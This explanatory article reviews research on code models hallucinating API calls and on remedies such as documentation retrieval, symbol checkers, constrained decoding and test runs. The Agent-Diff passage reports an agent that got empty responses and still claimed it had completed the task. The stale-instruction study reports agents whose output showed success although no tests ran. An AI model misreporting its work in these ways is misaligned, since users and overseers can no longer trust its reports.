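*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* tested this in 2024 with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each task stops just before a call to one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and the model has to write that call. A call counts as valid if it has the right name and acceptable arguments, so the failures include misused real functions as well as invented ones.

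The researchers also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. GPT-4o wrote valid calls to 93.66% of the functions that appear more than 100 times, but to only 38.58% of those that appear ten times or fewer.

The researchers had the model write a first attempt, then searched for functions with similar names. They added the documentation they found to the prompt and asked the model again. To test the effect of poor retrieval, they made the search return the right function only half the time.

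| Valid calls by GPT-4o | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Documentation every time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Documentation only when a check calls for it | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

Adding documentation to the prompt helped with rare functions, but GPT-4o's score on common ones fell by 39.02 points. The model could already write most of those calls correctly, and half the time the added documentation described a different function.

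The last row shows a more selective method. The model gets documentation only if its first attempt names a function that isn't in an index of all the real functions, or if it gave any part of the name a probability below 0.8. With this method, GPT-4o received documentation for about 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones, and it did better on both than without documentation.

The index check flags a nonexistent function even when the model assigns it a high probability, which matters because models can produce the same invented name every time. The probability threshold can wrongly flag a real function that the model assigned a low probability. To use the index check for a video editor, someone would first have to compile a complete list of its commands and settings.

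A short extract from the documentation can help almost as much as the full page. When StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, was always given the name of the right function, its valid calls rose from 42% to 53%. Adding a list of arguments raised this to 87%. The full page raised it only to 89% and took 13 times as much space.

### What newer models do with documentation

Models can write broken code even when they are given correct documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 270 functions that had changed or appeared after the models' training. With the right documentation in the prompt, 66% of the programs that used the updated function ran, compared with 43% when the prompt had just a short note about the change. Some of the failed programs relied on behaviour that the function did not have.

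More recent models did better on a smaller test of a different kind. *AI Agent Evaluations*, from the website-building framework Next.js, tests coding agents on 21 tasks. In its March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 71% of the tasks without supplied documentation and all of them with it. GPT 5.4 went from 86% to 95% with documentation, a difference of two tasks.

An agent also has to open the documentation. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, first put the documentation in a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent never loaded the skill in 56% of the tests, and its success rate stayed at 53%, the same as with no documentation. Explicitly telling the agent to use the skill raised the rate to 79%. Putting an index of the documentation in a file that the agent always reads gave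 a success rate of 100%. These tests concentrated on features newer than the models' training data, where documentation should help most.

Google's developers found a similarly large effect in a test with 117 requests for code that uses Google's Gemini models (Schmid and McDonald, 2026, *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*). With a skill that pointed to the documentation, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. But an answer failed only if it used one of Google's old libraries, so the test measured outdated knowledge rather than invention.

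Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, did count inventions separately. They gave five models 300 programming tasks each, all involving fast-changing Python frameworks. Their system finds the official documentation, extracts working examples and has the model write code from them. It then checks the code against the documentation and PyPI, and sends any errors back to the model.

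Across the five models, the number of invented libraries, modules and classes fell from 164 to 76. For GPT-5, it fell from 28 to 11. DeepSeek-V3 made 196 library errors of all kinds on its own, 177 with the system but without documentation retrieval, and 114 with the full system. Documentation therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, but more than 40% of the inventions remained despite both the documentation and the checks.

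Documentation adds less when the model already knows the product or can read its code. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind the long-established web framework, gave a low-cost model called Luna extra guides and API pages. Luna then used the framework's own functions more often, but its success rate barely changed. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) asked agents to fix problems in existing software. A good description of the relevant file raised the average share of tests passed from 0.08 to 0.71 when the file was withheld, but made no difference when the agent could read it.

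The benefit of documentation is clearer with a feature newer than the training data. In July 2025, the online storage service Box introduced shared "hubs" for organizing content. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a task involving hubs. Without documentation, it tried a different Box feature called Collections, got empty responses and reported that it had finished the task. With documentation, it used the right functions and completed the task. However, documentation lowered the models' average score by four points on Linear, a project-tracking service.

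### Checking the answer afterwards

A registry check is the simplest test of a finished answer. Before any package is installed, a program looks up its name in the registry and rejects it if the name isn't there. The check doesn't detect whether an attacker has published a package under a name that models tend to invent.

To check functions and constants, the checker needs a list of what each library contains. *Hallucination Inspector* builds this list from the official Android documentation. It splits the generated code into names and works out which kind of object each function is called on, because a function that exists for one kind of object may not exist for another. It does this without running the code.

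Its developers tested it on 51 updates of old Android code, with each update written separately by two open models. Everything it flagged was a real invention. It found 73% of one model's inventions and 90% of the other's. GPT-5-mini, judging the same code, found 67% and 56%, respectively, and between a third and a half of what it flagged was valid. The tool missed some calls with the wrong kind of argument and some invented functions that shared a name with a real one. These percentages are rough because the test covered only 51 updates on one platform.

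Python is harder to check because the type of a value can change while a program runs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues reported detection rates of 14% to 85% for static analysis tools, but these rates include faulty programs that a tool flagged for an unrelated reason. The researchers therefore examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each of three sets of problems. The tools had identified the actual fault in 38%, 4% and 10% of the failures in the three sets, respectively. Better tools of the same kind could reach at most 77%, 70.5% and 48.5%.

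Static analysis cannot catch the rest, even in principle. Some errors depend on the data, such as a column that mixes numbers and text, and can't be seen in the code alone. Others come from unclear requests or mistakes in the tests. In two of the three sets, unclear requests caused more than a third of the failures, so the upper limits partly reflect flaws in the problems, not just undetected inventions.

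A model may fail to repair an invented feature even after a tool has found it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave the faulty programs and the tools' reports to another model, o3-mini. More of the programs then ran, but in most cases invented features made up about the same share of the remaining errors. The researchers conclude that repair left the hallucinations largely in place.

That share can stay the same while the number of inventions falls, so a rough count is more informative. For code by GPT-4, the study's figures imply that repair guided by Pyright, the more successful tool, reduced invented features from about 75 to 68 per 1,000 answers (about 9%) on one set of problems, and from about 19 to 4 (more than three-quarters) on another, which covered only seven popular libraries. On both sets, o3-mini did slightly better without Pyright's report.

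Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. Miranda-Pena and colleagues turned the libraries' documentation into a grammar, a set of rules for valid calls, and blocked any token that would break those rules. They tried this with three small models on all three sets of problems. Invented features became rarer in six of the nine combinations of model and problem set and more common in the other three. The share of correct answers fell in six of the nine.

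Blocking invalid names may not be enough. In one example, a model had to draw a horizontal chart and used a parameter that the charting library did not accept. When the grammar restricted it to valid parameters, the chart was no longer what the user had asked for. The model still lacked the information it needed to make the chart horizontal, which the grammar couldn't provide.

### Why a true name can carry a false claim

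All these checks compare names with a list of what exists. The OpenCage phone script would pass them because only its claim about the coordinates was false.

A checker would have to interpret that claim and compare it with what the function returns. Documentation may not help either, if it describes what the coordinates mean but never mentions phones. The same problem arises when an assistant says that a real export command can write a file format it doesn't support. A list of commands would confirm that the command exists, which might even make the answer look more reliable.

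### What running the code can and cannot correct

A call to a nonexistent function usually fails as soon as the program reaches it, and the model can use the error message to correct the call. The newest agents benefit from such retries. On the coding tasks in Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which cover another web framework, GPT 6.2 Astra succeeded 84% of the time on the first try and 97% with retries included. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 eventually solved every task. These figures do not show how many of the first failures involved invented features.

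Running a real function is much less effective at correcting false beliefs about what it does. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, gave models 741 short Python functions but hid the code and the original names. A model saw two examples of each function's inputs and outputs. It could then try its own inputs until it submitted a description of the function.

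The best model, which the researchers call Claude-4-Opus, still described more than 45% of the functions poorly. Most models did no better than they had with only the two examples, and the others improved only slightly.

In nearly half of the failures by the three strongest models, the model had tried too few revealing inputs. In another 43%, it settled on a description that its own results contradicted. For example, Claude-4-Opus got "False" from a function for "ABC" but still concluded that the function returns "True" for any text with a capital letter. The function looks for a capital letter that follows a lowercase one. The models rarely made up results.

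This experiment does not test invented features directly, and because the names were hidden, the models had little chance to rely on a category prior. A descriptive name might lead a model to the right answer sooner, or it might make a wrong first guess harder to give up. Practice in exploring seems to help. Ashok and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to try informative inputs and not stop too early, and it then matched GPT-5-mini.

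Some inventions and mistakes also produce no error. Linux ignored the made-up password settings in Vaidya and colleagues' test, so an administrator could not have detected them from a successful run. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), coding agents followed an outdated instruction for testing a program. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one attempt to follow it ran no tests, yet the computer reported success because the agent had passed the output through a second program that shortened it. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run.

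Running code removes many invented names but can leave errors about how the software behaves. A model is more likely to detect these errors if it tests a case whose correct result is known in advance.

### What users of ordinary programs can do

Someone who needs help with a video editor has no symbol checker, but can still ask the model whether the program has a stabilizer before asking how to use it. In the tests with invented terms, models fabricated less often when asked whether something existed than when asked what it meant. Those terms did not come from software, so the result may not hold for product features. Models also sometimes deny that real things exist, so a "no" needs checking too.

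The next step is to ask for the relevant page of the official documentation and open it. Giving the assistant access to the documentation isn't enough. In the study by Khurana and colleagues, that access made the instructions more accurate, but the participants could not recognize the difference. A user should therefore look on the page for the exact name of the command and check which edition and version of the program the page covers.

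Trying the command is often quicker still, and working on a copy of the file makes it safe. If the menu item is missing, the user can tell the assistant which version they have and ask again, but should be wary if the model just says the command is in another menu. If a command or script runs, the user can test it on a case with a known answer. Anyone who looked up their own phone with the OpenCage script would probably have seen at once that the location was wrong.

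### What makers can do

A software maker can state plainly in its documentation that a product lacks a feature. OpenCage published such a page for its customers, and it may also help models that search the web. Many documentation searches match words, so if no page about a video editor contains "stabilize", a search may return nothing or an unrelated page. CloudAPIBench showed that the wrong page can badly mislead a model. A sentence such as "This editor cannot stabilize footage" gives the search a relevant result.

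The evidence that such statements work is indirect. Arman and Molybog gave a small model descriptions that included one, three or all five of the settings it had to report. The model recovered as many settings as each description included, and lengthening the description without adding facts made no difference. A maker who wants a model to know about a limitation should probably state it rather than rely on the model to infer it from an omission. The list of limitations can be short if it covers features that rival products have and that customers keep asking about.

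Makers can also publish documentation in a form that models read easily. Next.js now ships with its documentation, so an agent can read the pages for the version it is using. Adding ".md" to the address of any page on the documentation site gives a plain-text version. Next.js also adds instructions to a project, telling agents that the framework may differ from their training data and that they should read the relevant guide before writing code.

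Software makers can also help users catch invented settings by having programs reject unknown settings with an error message, instead of ignoring them as Linux did. Or they can build the invented feature, as Soundslice did.

### What the remedies cost

The safest model would abstain whenever it was unsure, but that could make it much less useful. In the earlier example of the obscure video editors, withholding every claim with a 0.78 probability of being correct would prevent 22 false answers in every hundred but lose 78 correct ones. Training can have a similar side effect. When Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to refuse questions it was likely to get wrong, it also refused many that it had previously answered correctly. Hedging uncertain answers instead of withholding them preserves much of their benefit.

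Looking things up and checking them takes time. The selective method in CloudAPIBench needs a first attempt, a search and a second attempt, so its developers warn that it may not suit tasks where speed is crucial. Constrained decoding increased the average answer time from 22 to 35 seconds. Giving the model more text to read also costs money, because companies usually charge for each token.

In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), an agent consulted the documentation of particle simulation software. One keyword lookup used 3,381 tokens. In a separate example, the agent browsed a list of commands, chose one with a plausible name, read its documentation, found that it did something else and went back to the list. Such lookups are worthwhile when they prevent an error in a long simulation, but they would be wasteful for a command the model already knew.

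Documentation can also be wrong or out of date, and a model may follow it anyway. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 356 public software projects with instruction files for agents. In 23% of them, the files referred to code that no longer existed. In one test, an outdated file included an instruction to store money as decimal fractions, although the code used whole cents. The agents followed the instruction, which could have caused rounding errors.

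The proposed fix is a single sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code when the two disagree. That works only if the agent can see the code, so it would not help someone asking about a commercial video editor. Schmid and McDonald acknowledge a related problem with Google's skill. Users have to update it by hand, and an old copy could eventually do more harm than good.

A link to documentation can also make a false answer more convincing. The page may be genuine but describe another edition of the program, a paid plug-in or a different feature with a similar name. A user who sees the official logo and a familiar product name may not read far enough to notice. An assistant could reduce this risk by quoting the sentence that supports its claim, so the user can find it on the page. If the assistant finds no such sentence, it should say that the feature is a guess.
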